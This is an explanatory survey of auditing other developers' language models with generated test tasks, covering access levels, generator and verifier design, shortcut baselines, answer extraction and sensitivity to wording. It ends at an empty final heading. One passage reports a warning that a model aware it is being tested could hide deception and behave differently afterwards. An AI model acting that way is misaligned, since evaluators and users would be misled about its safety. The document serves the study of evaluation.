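# Auditing third-party language models with synthetic tasks: design choices and what the results can establish

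## What does it mean to audit someone else's language model with synthetic tasks?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. To produce an answer, software repeatedly runs the model, picks a token and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. Auditing a model means testing in a structured way whether it fits some description, such as that it can do arithmetic or that it refuses certain requests. An auditor tests a model they did not train, and usually has no say over the training and knows little about it. A common approach is to have a computer program generate hundreds of small problems with their answers, give the problems to the model, and draw conclusions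 from its score.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, which produces a base model (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because pages with one exam question tend to have others. Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which treats the question as a request. Developers do this by training the model further on sample responses, rewarding outputs that people prefer and, for mathematics and code, rewarding answers that a program can check. These checkable problems closely resemble an auditor's test problems, which is one reason the scores are hard to interpret.

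Customers often interact with more than the model itself. The same report distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, in which the developer has added filters, tools and a chat interface to several models. In such a system, a refusal may come from a filter and a correct sum may come from a calculator.

### Weights and endpoints

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights and serve the model through an endpoint, a network address that receives a customer's text and sends back the model's output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call work through a plain endpoint black-box access. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate values inside the network as it processes an input), the gradients (which show how a small change in any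 of these numbers would alter the output) and the freedom to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two and includes, for example, an endpoint that also returns token probabilities. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access.

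Suppose a model answers 31 to a sum that comes to 32. Over a plain endpoint, the auditor can ask again or reword the question. With the weights, the auditor can also see how much probability the model gave to 32, use gradients to search for wordings that make it fail, or fine-tune it on a few hundred sums to find out whether it already had the ability but wasn't using it. The auditor can also keep the weights and test the same model next year, whereas a provider may replace the model behind an endpoint. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a commercial endpoint can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and that rate limits can keep an auditor from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

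Synthetic tasks appeal to outside auditors largely because they require only the ability to query the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least this access. The answers certainly come from the system under test, the company need not expose its code or data, and the same test works on models built in quite different ways. Casper and colleagues are less satisfied with query access because the range of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can miss failures elsewhere. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since Cen and Alur grant that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or practices and often need supplementing. But they doubt that auditors usually need access to the whole training pipeline.

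### A small task family

A template is a fixed wording with slots, such as this one:

> {A} has {n} {things}. {A} gives {k} of them to {B}. {B} gives {j} back. How many {things} does {A} have now?

The generator is the program that fills the slots. It takes settings, such as how large the numbers may be and how often the things change hands, and a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices so that the same seed always gives the same problem. One run might yield: "Ines has 40 marbles. Ines gives 13 of them to Omar. Omar gives 5 back. How many marbles does Ines have now?" That is an instance. Since the generator chose the numbers, it can also work out the answer, 40 − 13 + 5 = 32. A second program, the verifier, finds the number in the model's reply and compares it with 32. Everything the generator can produce, over all its settings and templates, makes up the synthetic task family.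 The probe set is the fixed collection of instances that an auditor uses in one audit, perhaps 200 of them. (It has nothing to do with the "probes" with which researchers read a model's internal activations.)

One reason to use synthetic tasks is that their answers are correct by construction, so nobody has to write an answer key or argue over it. Another is that the auditor can set the difficulty. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents the bAbI tasks, which ask about people who walk around a simulated house and carry things. Some of the tasks differ mainly in how many statements the reader has to combine. A memory network that looked up two statements before answering scored 100 per cent on questions that needed one or two statements and 20 per cent on questions that needed three. The score dropped when a question needed more statements than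 the network could look up, and a version that could look up more scored 100 per cent on the three-statement questions.

The remaining reason to use synthetic tasks is that auditors can generate new instances by changing the seed. This helps against contamination, which is the presence of test items, close variants or other output of the same generator in a model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination among the causes of what it calls an "evaluation gap", in which systems that do well in tests often do worse in real conditions. New marble problems deal with leaked answers, but they help less if the developer has trained the model on ten million marble problems from the same program.

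A flawlessly engineered test, such as one that asks a model to count Ines's marbles, can have little bearing on the work a company buys access for, such as reading contracts or repairing software. Weston and colleagues recognized this from the start. They described their tasks as a complement to real data, not a substitute for it, and wanted any method that solved all twenty to succeed on real data as well.

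bAbI also differed from an audit in its purpose, which was to compare learning methods. Each method trained on 1,000 questions per task and was tested on another 1,000. Five years later, in *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied generated tests to finished products. Their tool, CheckList, fills templates from word lists and also makes paired tests, in which a change to the input, such as a different city name, should not change the output. Through paid endpoints, they tested programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that label text as positive or negative. All three failed between 90 and 100 per cent of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Later benchmarks for large language models use similar methods. Some turn school mathematics problems into templates and fill in new names and numbers, and others generate logic puzzles of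 a chosen size.

### Outside evaluation in 2026

Some institutes now specialise in testing other people's models. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper and three co-authors counted 449 reports on leading models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023, with 1,120 distinct findings. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Evaluators have often worked in poor conditions. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, while the European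 Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days.

In the autumn of 2026 the debate turned to embedding, which means letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees. Evaluators have so far obtained less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms it accepted. The pilot lasts six weeks and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce receives no payment and will not publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.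 Transluce states that this is not comparable to employee-level access, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised more.

Even with better terms, someone still has to decide what to ask the model and what its replies imply. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states this problem in its title. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents help an auditor no more than none, and that auditors need people to talk to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably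 measure what assessors want to measure. Models can also recognize that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could then appear harmless in the test and act differently afterwards. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that evaluations depend on assumptions, and that people who feel sure of a conclusion may be relying on assumptions they have never stated.

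### Six kinds of claim

Cen and Alur propose to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor decides in advance what to presume about the system, who carries the burden of proof and what error rate is tolerable, then calculates how much evidence is needed. This works only if the auditor has specified which claim to test. Suppose a model gets 183 of 200 marble problems right. People may cite that score to support any of six claims, each of which needs evidence beyond the score.

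1. This model gave these answers. The claim is about the past and is the most modest of the six, but it still requires a record of the exact model, the prompts, the settings and the raw replies, as well as a verifier that marked them correctly.
2. It would score about the same on new instances. Here the auditor needs statistics, and has to say what "new" covers: other numbers in the same sentence, or other sentences too.
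3. It has an ability, or lacks one, such as keeping track of quantities that change hands. The auditor needs grounds for thinking that the marble problems measure that ability (their construct validity) and that the wording, the format or old training data did not produce the result.
4. It will behave this way in real use, for instance when a shop has it keep the stock records. That takes a comparison with some outcome measured separately, such as errors in actual stock records; the term for a test's success in predicting such an outcome is criterion validity.
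5. It never does a certain thing, for instance report that somebody holds fewer than zero marbles. Two hundred clean replies are evidence about 200 inputs, and the claim extends to all the inputs that nobody tried.
6. It behaves so for a certain reason. Perhaps the 17 wrong answers came from losing track of who held what, or perhaps the word "back" caused them. To tell these apart the auditor has to vary the suspected cause while holding the rest still, or look inside the model, which a plain endpoint rules out.

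## How is a family of synthetic tasks built?

A designer must first specify which ability the tasks should require. Suppose a delivery firm wants a model to trace parcels through handover records, where each record gives only the next depot. The model must be able to follow a chain of references, where each item points to the next. A model with this ability should reach the right depot regardless of the depots' names or the order of the records, so the generator should vary both. It should also control the length of the chain.

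One small example task uses eight coloured boxes, each holding a note that names another box. The notes form a single cycle, so anyone who keeps following them visits all eight boxes before returning to the start. The model must name the box reached after k steps from a given box, with k from 1 to 7. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a collection of 50 generators, includes nearly the same task, which is to find where a given number of hops leads in a random network where every point has exactly one successor.

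*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) treats a task family as a pair, a generator G and a verifier V. Each instance x has two parts, the text that the model reads and a hidden state, which is the program's structured record of the problem. Where the state allows only one correct answer, a solver S computes it, and V(x, a) is 1 if a proposed answer a matches S(state), ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization, and 0 otherwise. In the boxes example, the state is the cycle, the starting box and k, and the solver is a short loop that follows the notes k times. The solver uses only the state, so if the text describes a different problem, the answer key will be wrong and the program won't detect the error.

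### The generator and its settings

The generator shuffles the eight colours, using the seed, and gives each box a note naming the next colour in the shuffled order. The last box names the first. One seed might give this cycle:

> red → green → black → white → yellow → blue → grey → brown → red

Starting from red, the first three steps lead to green, black and then white. Red's note can name any of seven boxes, the next note any of the remaining six, and so on, so there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 possible cycles.

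The designer could also hand out the eight notes at random and discard every arrangement that isn't a single cycle. This wastes effort, because on average only one arrangement in eight passes, but for more complicated tasks, generating and filtering is often the only practical way. Without either method, red and green might name each other, and "six steps from red" would alternate between those two boxes and end at red. The answer key would still be right, but the instance would test much less than an instance labeled k = 6 should.

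*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) sorts a generator's settings into difficulty parameters, such as the number of points in a network, structural parameters, such as the type of constraint, and stylistic parameters, such as names and number formats, which should not affect difficulty. In the box task, k is a poor difficulty parameter, because k steps forward round an eight-box cycle end in the same place as 8 − k steps back. A model can answer a k = 7 question, for example, by finding the single note that names the starting box. No question needs more than four lookups, and the hardest value of k may well be 4. An auditor who didn't notice this could see scores fall up to k = 4 and then recover, and wrongly attribute the pattern to the model's memory. Using twenty boxes and keeping k at 7 or below removes the problem, because the way back is then at least thirteen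 steps.

In larger families too, an instance's difficulty can differ from what its settings suggest. One remedy is to measure each instance after generating it. *seqBench* (2025), a set of route-finding tasks with locked doors and keys, labels every instance with its measured logical depth so that users can select instances by that depth.

### Answers, and instances to throw away

For the boxes, the program builds the state and then solves it. Choosing the answer first and building a problem around it can also be convenient. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places by fixed rules. Engineers use them to model software and factories. One question is whether a net can get stuck. The generator chooses yes or no, builds a core that guarantees that answer, and then adds parts that cannot change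 it. Another is how many different arrangements of tokens are possible within a given number of moves. Any working part added to the net could change that count, so a solver has to explore the finished net. Koussios and colleagues then checked every instance independently, with either the solver or counterexamples, including those whose answers should have been correct by construction.

That precaution is worth the trouble. Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections, Reasoning Gym and a set of logic-puzzle generators called SynLogic, and confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One of those nine generators produces futoshiki, a puzzle in which the solver fills a grid with numbers so that no number repeats in a row or column and every "greater than" or "less than" sign between neighbouring cells holds. The program filled a grid correctly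 but then placed the signs at random, regardless of the numbers. Each sign had an even chance of being false, so with the usual four signs, only one stored solution in sixteen would be expected to satisfy its puzzle. In a scheduling task, the text put one person in a time zone an hour ahead, but the code just marked the last hour of that person's day as busy.

Sileo and colleagues found such faults partly by having people and strong models read the code. They also gave the easiest instances to a modest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and treated every lost mark as a possible fault in the task. Any auditor can easily do the same, but this check only catches scorers that reject correct answers. It would miss a fault like the one in a Reasoning Gym scorer that gave full marks to any answer that wasn't empty, because such a fault never lowers a model's score. The audit does not rank the collections,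 since Sileo and colleagues had corrected their own over many rounds and knew whose code they were reading. But it does show that a new program can't be assumed to be "correct by construction", one of the main attractions of synthetic tasks, until it has been well tested.

Some instances have no solution, and researchers have marked models wrong for failing River Crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve. In the artificial websites of *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), impossible tasks passed as feasible at a rate of 12.4 per cent before checking and repair, and 2.3 per cent after. The estimate comes from a separately written checker and from replaying a sample of the tasks, which matters because the repair program's own checker would naturally pass the program's repairs.

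Other instances have more than one defensible answer. Each box holds only one note, so the path never forks and the state determines a single answer, but the wording of the question can still be ambiguous. If the prompt asks for "the third box along from red", a reader who counts red as the first box will say black, and a reader who starts counting at the next box will say white, so the prompt has to define what counts as a step.

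### The text, and a fault that hides in it

With the cycle above, the finished prompt could look like this:

```
Eight boxes each hold a note that names another box.
The yellow box's note names blue.
The black box's note names white.
The brown box's note names red.
The red box's note names green.
The blue box's note names grey.
The white box's note names yellow.
The grey box's note names brown.
The green box's note names black.
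One step means reading a box's note and going to the box it names.
Start at the red box and take 3 steps. Which box are you at?
Put only the colour on the last line of your reply.
```

A programmer in a hurry would probably print the notes in the order the chain visits the boxes, starting with the red box, rather than in this jumbled order. The first line then names green, the second black and the third white, and the answer for k steps is always the box named in line k. A model that counts lines and never follows a note scores 100 per cent. The auditor sees a perfect score at every k and reports that the model can follow chains of seven references. Reading the replies would not reveal the fault, because they are all correct.

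Shuffling the lines solves this problem. In a random order, the note in line k is equally likely to name any of the eight boxes, so counting lines scores 12.5 per cent. Starting the printout at another point in the cycle doesn't help much, since the model can find red's line and count from there.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) takes similar precautions with logic problems. Its generator makes up new random words for every instance, so that knowledge of the world cannot help, and shuffles the statements and answer options. To produce a conclusion that does not follow, it corrupts a randomly chosen statement in the proof, because corrupting the same position every time would reveal the answer. Koussios and colleagues shuffle the labels on each Petri net's parts for the same reason, since the parts a generator creates first would otherwise have the lowest numbers.

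Eight lines can be arranged in 40,320 orders. Combined with the 5,040 cycles, this gives 203,212,800 different prompts for a single question such as "three steps from red". But their variety is limited, because the cycles differ only in how the colours are arranged and all the prompts use the same wording. A model that misreads the phrase "the box it names" will misread it in every prompt.

### The verifier

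Even a verifier that only has to check for one colour can make mistakes. Suppose the right answer is "white" and a model replies "red, green, black, white". A verifier that takes the first colour it finds marks this wrong. One that takes the last colour marks it right, but fails on "white, not black". Asking for the colour alone on the last line avoids most of these errors, but it penalises a model that follows the chain correctly and ignores the instruction.

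Many tasks have several correct answers, and a verifier that compares replies with one stored answer will reject the others. A better verifier checks whether the reply does what the question asked. The scorers in Reasoning Core carry out proposed plans, compile proofs and run programs.

Designers can test a verifier by giving it replies whose correctness they already know. For the boxes, these should include the right colour in several formats, each wrong colour, an empty reply and a reply that lists all eight colours. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind, on 100 tasks that use scientific software. The test gave a verifier 400 harmless variations of correct outputs and 800 corrupted outputs, none of which it had seen before. Some of the corrupted outputs had wrong units or mixed results from different scenarios.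 The verifier judged 1,191 of the 1,200 outputs correctly (99.25 per cent), but it rejected six of the 24 valid outputs that were geometric shapes. At that rate, an auditor whose tasks were mostly about geometry would mark about a quarter of correct answers wrong.

The checks in published benchmarks can be considerably worse. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the official verifier accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the checks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a lower failure rate, with the checks in six of 66 tasks accepting an output that reviewers had judged defective. People wrote most of these checks task by task, for work much messier than naming a colour, so the rates don't apply to simple generated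 puzzles.

### What guessing and simple tricks score

To interpret a score, the auditor needs to know what a model could get without the ability. In the box task the answer is never the starting box, so a guess among the other seven is right one time in seven, or 14.3 per cent. A model that solves a share p of the instances and guesses on the rest will score p + (1 − p)/7 on average. A score of 57.1 per cent therefore corresponds to p = 0.5, so the model may have solved only half the instances. The formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the seven boxes when it doesn't know the answer. Real models often don't, but the correction is still useful.

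Guessing can earn a surprisingly high score on a benchmark that averages different kinds of question. PetriBench gives equal weight to four categories. Two have yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, where guessing scores 50 per cent, and two ask for an exact number, where guessing scores almost nothing. The overall baseline is therefore about 25 per cent. On the hard level, Mistral Large 3 scored 23.8 per cent, and a reader who didn't know the baseline might think it could solve a quarter of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77.8 per cent.

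Next the designer writes some deliberately crude programs and runs them on the tasks. One could count lines, and another could always answer with the colour in the starting box's own note, which is right every time at k = 1 and never otherwise. Over equal numbers of questions at each k, that trick also scores 14.3 per cent, so it does not distort the overall score, but its success at k = 1 shows that those questions test only whether a model can find a line. Auditors should therefore report the score at each k separately. Sileo and colleagues recommend trying baselines that use only the most common answer, the words in the prompt, its length or its formatting. If any of these does much better than chance, the designer should rebalance the answers, remove the clue or drop the task. Koussios and colleagues ran such a check on PetriBench and found that simple surface statistics did not reliably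 separate the answers.

These checks can miss faults. The line-counting program exposes the printing fault, but only if somebody thinks to count lines. A statistical classifier fitted to many features of the prompt would catch some tricks that nobody thought of, but it would miss any that depend on features it was not given.

### Frozen and fresh instances

The auditor can now draw a probe set, perhaps 210 instances with 30 for each value of k, and save the text, answers and seeds. Freezing the set gives every model the same questions, so no model can score higher because it drew easier ones. The auditor should also check for duplicates, because a small family can produce the same instance more than once. Stojanovski and colleagues write that procedural generation ensures no two instances are identical, but that depends on the size of the family. With only three boxes, there are two cycles,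 six line orders, three starting boxes and two useful values of k. That makes 72 prompts, so a set of 210 would have to contain repeats.

A frozen set of instances becomes less useful over time, because of contamination once it is public and because people make decisions based on its scores even if it stays private. The generator can then produce new instances at the same settings.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) offers both kinds. It tests defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until a counter-argument defeats it and may return if something defeats the counter-argument. Each task gives the model a list of premises and rules with meaningless names such as "ko9". In some tasks the model must classify given claims as justified, overruled or undecided. In others it must add rules or preferences to produce a requested result, and a program called a symbolic engine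 applies the additions and recomputes the status of every claim.

Five coordinates determine an instance:

> x = G(τ, ℓ, p, c, s)

Here τ is one of twelve tasks and ℓ is one of fifteen levels. The coordinate p sets whether the strength of two arguments is compared by the last uncertain rule in each or by the weakest element anywhere in them. c selects one of two ways to rank sets of such elements, and s is the seed. The generator produces a candidate, structural checks confirm that it contains the kind of conflict the task is about, and the engine computes the outcome. If a candidate fails, the program rejects it and tries again. To make the frozen benchmark, the program went through seeds until it had two accepted instances for every combination of τ, ℓ, p and c, which gives 12 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,440 instances. The release also includes the generators and verifiers.

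Every score depends on the engine, so Deveci and colleagues compared it with a second engine written by other people. The two engines assigned every claim the same status across 11,400 evaluations. They handled duplicate rules differently, but rescoring the affected answers changed no overall result by more than 0.1 percentage points. Agreement between the two engines is much stronger evidence than rerunning the original, which would repeat any mistakes.

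Deveci and colleagues warn that the levels represent richer structure, not calibrated difficulty. After they controlled for the structural properties of the problems, the level had no detectable effect in eleven of the twelve tasks. Many models also did better under one of the two ways of comparing arguments than under the other, but they caution that the problems themselves could account for some of the gap, because the generator produced separate problems for each. In the box task, an auditor can avoid this by keeping the cycle and the line order fixed and changing only k.

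A frozen set can stop being a neutral test of a model even without a leak, as happened with ArgGYM. Deveci and colleagues used one model's scores on the 1,440 instances to help choose what to train that model on, so they took another 1,440 with the same design for the main comparison.

An auditor who doesn't want to write generators can borrow them from Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100, each with a verifier and adjustable settings, in fields from algebra and geometry to logic and games. Stojanovski and colleagues built it mainly for training models. They note that it covers only single exchanges in text, and that generators work poorly in fields where good answers have no fixed form. Given the 13 defective tasks, an auditor should record the library version and test each generator before relying on it.

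### Tasks from templates and tasks from models

The box task starts from a formal structure, which a program turns into text. This lets the designer control the length of the chain, the position of every clue and the balance of the answers. The typical error is a mismatch between the structure, the text and the answer key. Such an error tends to be systematic, so it can ruin thousands of instances, though a programmer can repair them all at once. The prose is usually stiff and covers a narrow range of situations.

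Templates start instead with sentences that a person has written. *DecompSR* (2025) describes such hybrids as a way to balance control over the structure with more natural language. A well-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Errors in templates come from the values that fill the slots. In the marble template of the previous section, a poorly specified generator might give Ines 10 marbles and have her hand over 13, or have Omar return five marbles after receiving three. The arithmetic still produces a number, and the verifier still accepts it. The designer therefore has to state the constraints that the author of the sentence took for granted, in this case that k is at most n and j is at most k.

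A language model can write tasks with far more variety, including realistic ones with documents, databases and difficult colleagues, but each task can contain its own errors. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human check of 150 synthetic programming tasks, of which 90.0 per cent were well defined and 87.3 per cent had a correct reference solution. Most of the incorrect test labels came from test cases with an empty expected output, which a simple filter could remove, but the rest needed better checking.

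In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) try to prevent such errors by changing the order of work. A model first writes a blueprint with the path to the solution, the data it requires and the points the verifier will check. The system then builds the database and runs the solution on it to compute the answer, instead of trusting figures the model proposed. In one task, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asian suppliers are "hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to find 96 deliveries spread over two pages of results, work out that 78 (81.25 per cent) were on time, and compare this with a 90 per cent target in a policy table that also lists an 85 per cent target for something else.

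Many of the first drafts were faulty. Noronha and colleagues generated 350 candidates in an easier setting and 350 in a harder one, and after three rounds of repair they kept 297 and 280 respectively. They called a task hard if Claude Opus 4.6 averaged less than 0.30 on it over eight attempts. In the harder setting, the number of hard tasks fell from about 200 (57 per cent of the candidates) to about 109 (39 per cent of the tasks kept). The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143, even though there were 70 fewer tasks. Repair had evidently turned some apparently difficult tasks into ones the model could do, for example by supplying a missing record or correcting the answer.

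On these figures, roughly 45 per cent of the "hard" tasks were hard because of a defect. The estimate is uncertain because repairs may also have made some sound tasks easier. The rules did at least forbid repairing a valid task just because a model had failed it, which would have removed real difficulty too. An auditor who generated the same 350 tasks but skipped the repairs would have reported many more failures.

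## How much do wording, answer format and grading change the score?

Even with a sound task and a correct answer key, a model's score can vary widely depending on how the auditor obtains and marks its answers. The auditor can compare the probabilities the model assigns to a list of possible answers, or let the model write a reply and look for the answer in it.

### Comparing probabilities

In the eight-box task, the auditor can end the prompt with "Answer:" and check which of the eight colours the model makes most probable as the next word. That colour counts as its answer. When an option a has several tokens, the software adds up the logarithms of their probabilities, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

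> ℓ(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

Restricting a model to the listed options suits base models, which may not otherwise answer a question at all. According to *In Case You Missed It* (2024), this method gives meaningful results even partway through pre-training.

Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens favours short options, because every extra token lowers the sum. For example, an option with one token of probability 0.2 beats an option with three tokens of probability 0.5 each, whose total probability is 0.125. If the software divides each sum by the number of tokens, the longer option wins, with −0.69 against −1.61. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compare two other corrections in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* One divides by the number of characters. The other subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, so that "red"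 gains nothing from being a common word. The score also depends on the prompt's layout. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software scores the text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options, and the software scores the letters A, B, C and D.

Such details can change which model scores higher. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models, trained on different texts, under two setups that differed in layout, length correction and a few other choices. The higher-scoring model changed between setups in 12 of the 15 pairs. Qian and colleagues presumably chose these setups for their contrast, but both consist of common options.

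Instruction-tuned models cause a different problem. Evaluators often compare the probabilities of the option letters only at the first token of the reply, but a tuned model may start with a word like "Sure" instead. The first token can also match an option letter that isn't the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which would be read as A.

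*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' first-token choices with their written answers. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, the two differed 51 per cent of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat, which scored 41.0 per cent by text and 34.9 per cent by first token. The size of the error varies between models. In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), Gemma-7b-Inst scored 50.8 per cent by text and 30.2 per cent by first token, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Mistral-7b-Inst, which usually began with a letter as instructed, scored 53.6 per cent by text and 53.2 per cent by first token. An auditor using first tokens would have reported a 23-point gap between these two models, compared with about three points by text.

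Many endpoints don't return probabilities for the answer options. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore ranks options by probability for open-weight models and scores closed models on their written answers. *Global PIQA* (2025) makes a similar split between base and tuned models. Both arrangements are reasonable, but when two models are scored differently, the gap between them may come partly from the scoring.

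### Finding the answer in a written reply

When a model answers in free text, a program has to find the answer, usually by pattern matching: it searches for a phrase such as "the answer is" and takes what follows. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several such rules on models that reason at length before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3 per cent under the strictest rule and 89.6 per cent under a rule that allowed for more phrasings and for symbols such as dollar signs. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, it scored 15.3 per cent under the strict rule and 72.1 per cent under the rule built into a popular evaluation toolkit. Replies in which the program found no answer were counted as wrong, so the low scores mostly reflect how the model phrased its answers.

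The failures affect some models more than others. *ABCD* (2026) reports that its first pattern matched more than 95 per cent of outputs for most models but only 70 to 80 per cent for two DeepSeek models. It also describes a fallback in MMLU-Pro's code that, when the other patterns fail, accepts a standalone capital letter from A to J, which in English prose may well be the pronoun "I".

After extracting the answer, the grader compares it with the key. Exact match checks whether the two strings are the same, usually after removing differences in capitals and spacing. This works for a letter or a colour, but it would reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Symbolic equivalence solves this by parsing both answers as mathematics and testing whether they are equal. For answers with no fixed form, evaluators often ask another language model, called a judge, whether the reply matches the key. *Probing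 Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses string comparison for multiple-choice letters, symbolic tools for mathematics, and GPT-4.1 as a judge for short factual answers.

A model can also extract the answer for a program to mark. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reads each question and reply and returns only the letter chosen, with pattern matching as a backup. Jo and colleagues instead give the tested model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and have it state its answer again. This raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU-Pro score to 77.0 per cent. They acknowledge that the restated answer sometimes differs from the model's original one.

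### Does the wording change the answer or only the marking?

In 2023, language models seemed highly sensitive to trivial changes in their prompts. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the format of prompts, such as capitalization, the punctuation after a word like "Passage", and whether option labels looked like (A) or [A]. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they found, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

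Scores on simple generated tasks were no less sensitive to wording. *State of What Art?* (2024) includes tasks such as writing a word without a given letter. When the instruction ended in a colon instead of a full stop, one model's accuracy rose from 4 to 65 per cent. On another task, the same change cut a different model's accuracy from 61 to 19 per cent.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the scoring method explains some of the variation in scores between prompts. It tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates when answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model graded the written replies instead, the standard deviation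 fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

This comparison changed both the grader and the output being graded, since the first method used probabilities and the second used text. The improvement could therefore come largely from no longer scoring tuned models by their probabilities, which had misled evaluators about Gemma-7b-Inst. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, support this reading. Both methods used the written reply there, and a rule-based grader that simplified expressions and tested them for equivalence gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

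The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Hua and colleagues tested no base models, for which comparing probabilities is often the only practical method, so Sclar's warning still applies to them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the four open models' rank correlation was only 0.50 even when a judge graded the answers.

Individual answers also changed more than the averages did. Human annotators graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and for 27 per cent of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The average hardly changes if some answers improve while others get worse.

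In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured these flips directly, with a judge marking the answers. They reworded each problem about 20 times on average and had a model discard versions whose answer had changed. Phi-4 scored 93.4 per cent on the original GSM8K problems, but it got only 38.2 per cent right under every wording and 99.2 per cent right under at least one. Even a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of success on each wording would get all 21 versions right only 34 per cent of the time. The 38.2 per cent therefore means that one correct reply is weak evidence that the model can reliably solve that problem, not that a single choice of wording would lower Phi-4's overall score to 38 per cent.

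Newer models are still somewhat sensitive to how a question is written. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) had models write an option letter and recorded the largest loss from each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, but it lowered the score of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. Typos and spacing errors had a larger effect, lowering scores by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases may look harmless because a language model wrote them, in the tidy style that models find easy. An auditor whose template variants all come from a chatbot could underestimate the effect of wording for the same reason.

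### Judges are models too

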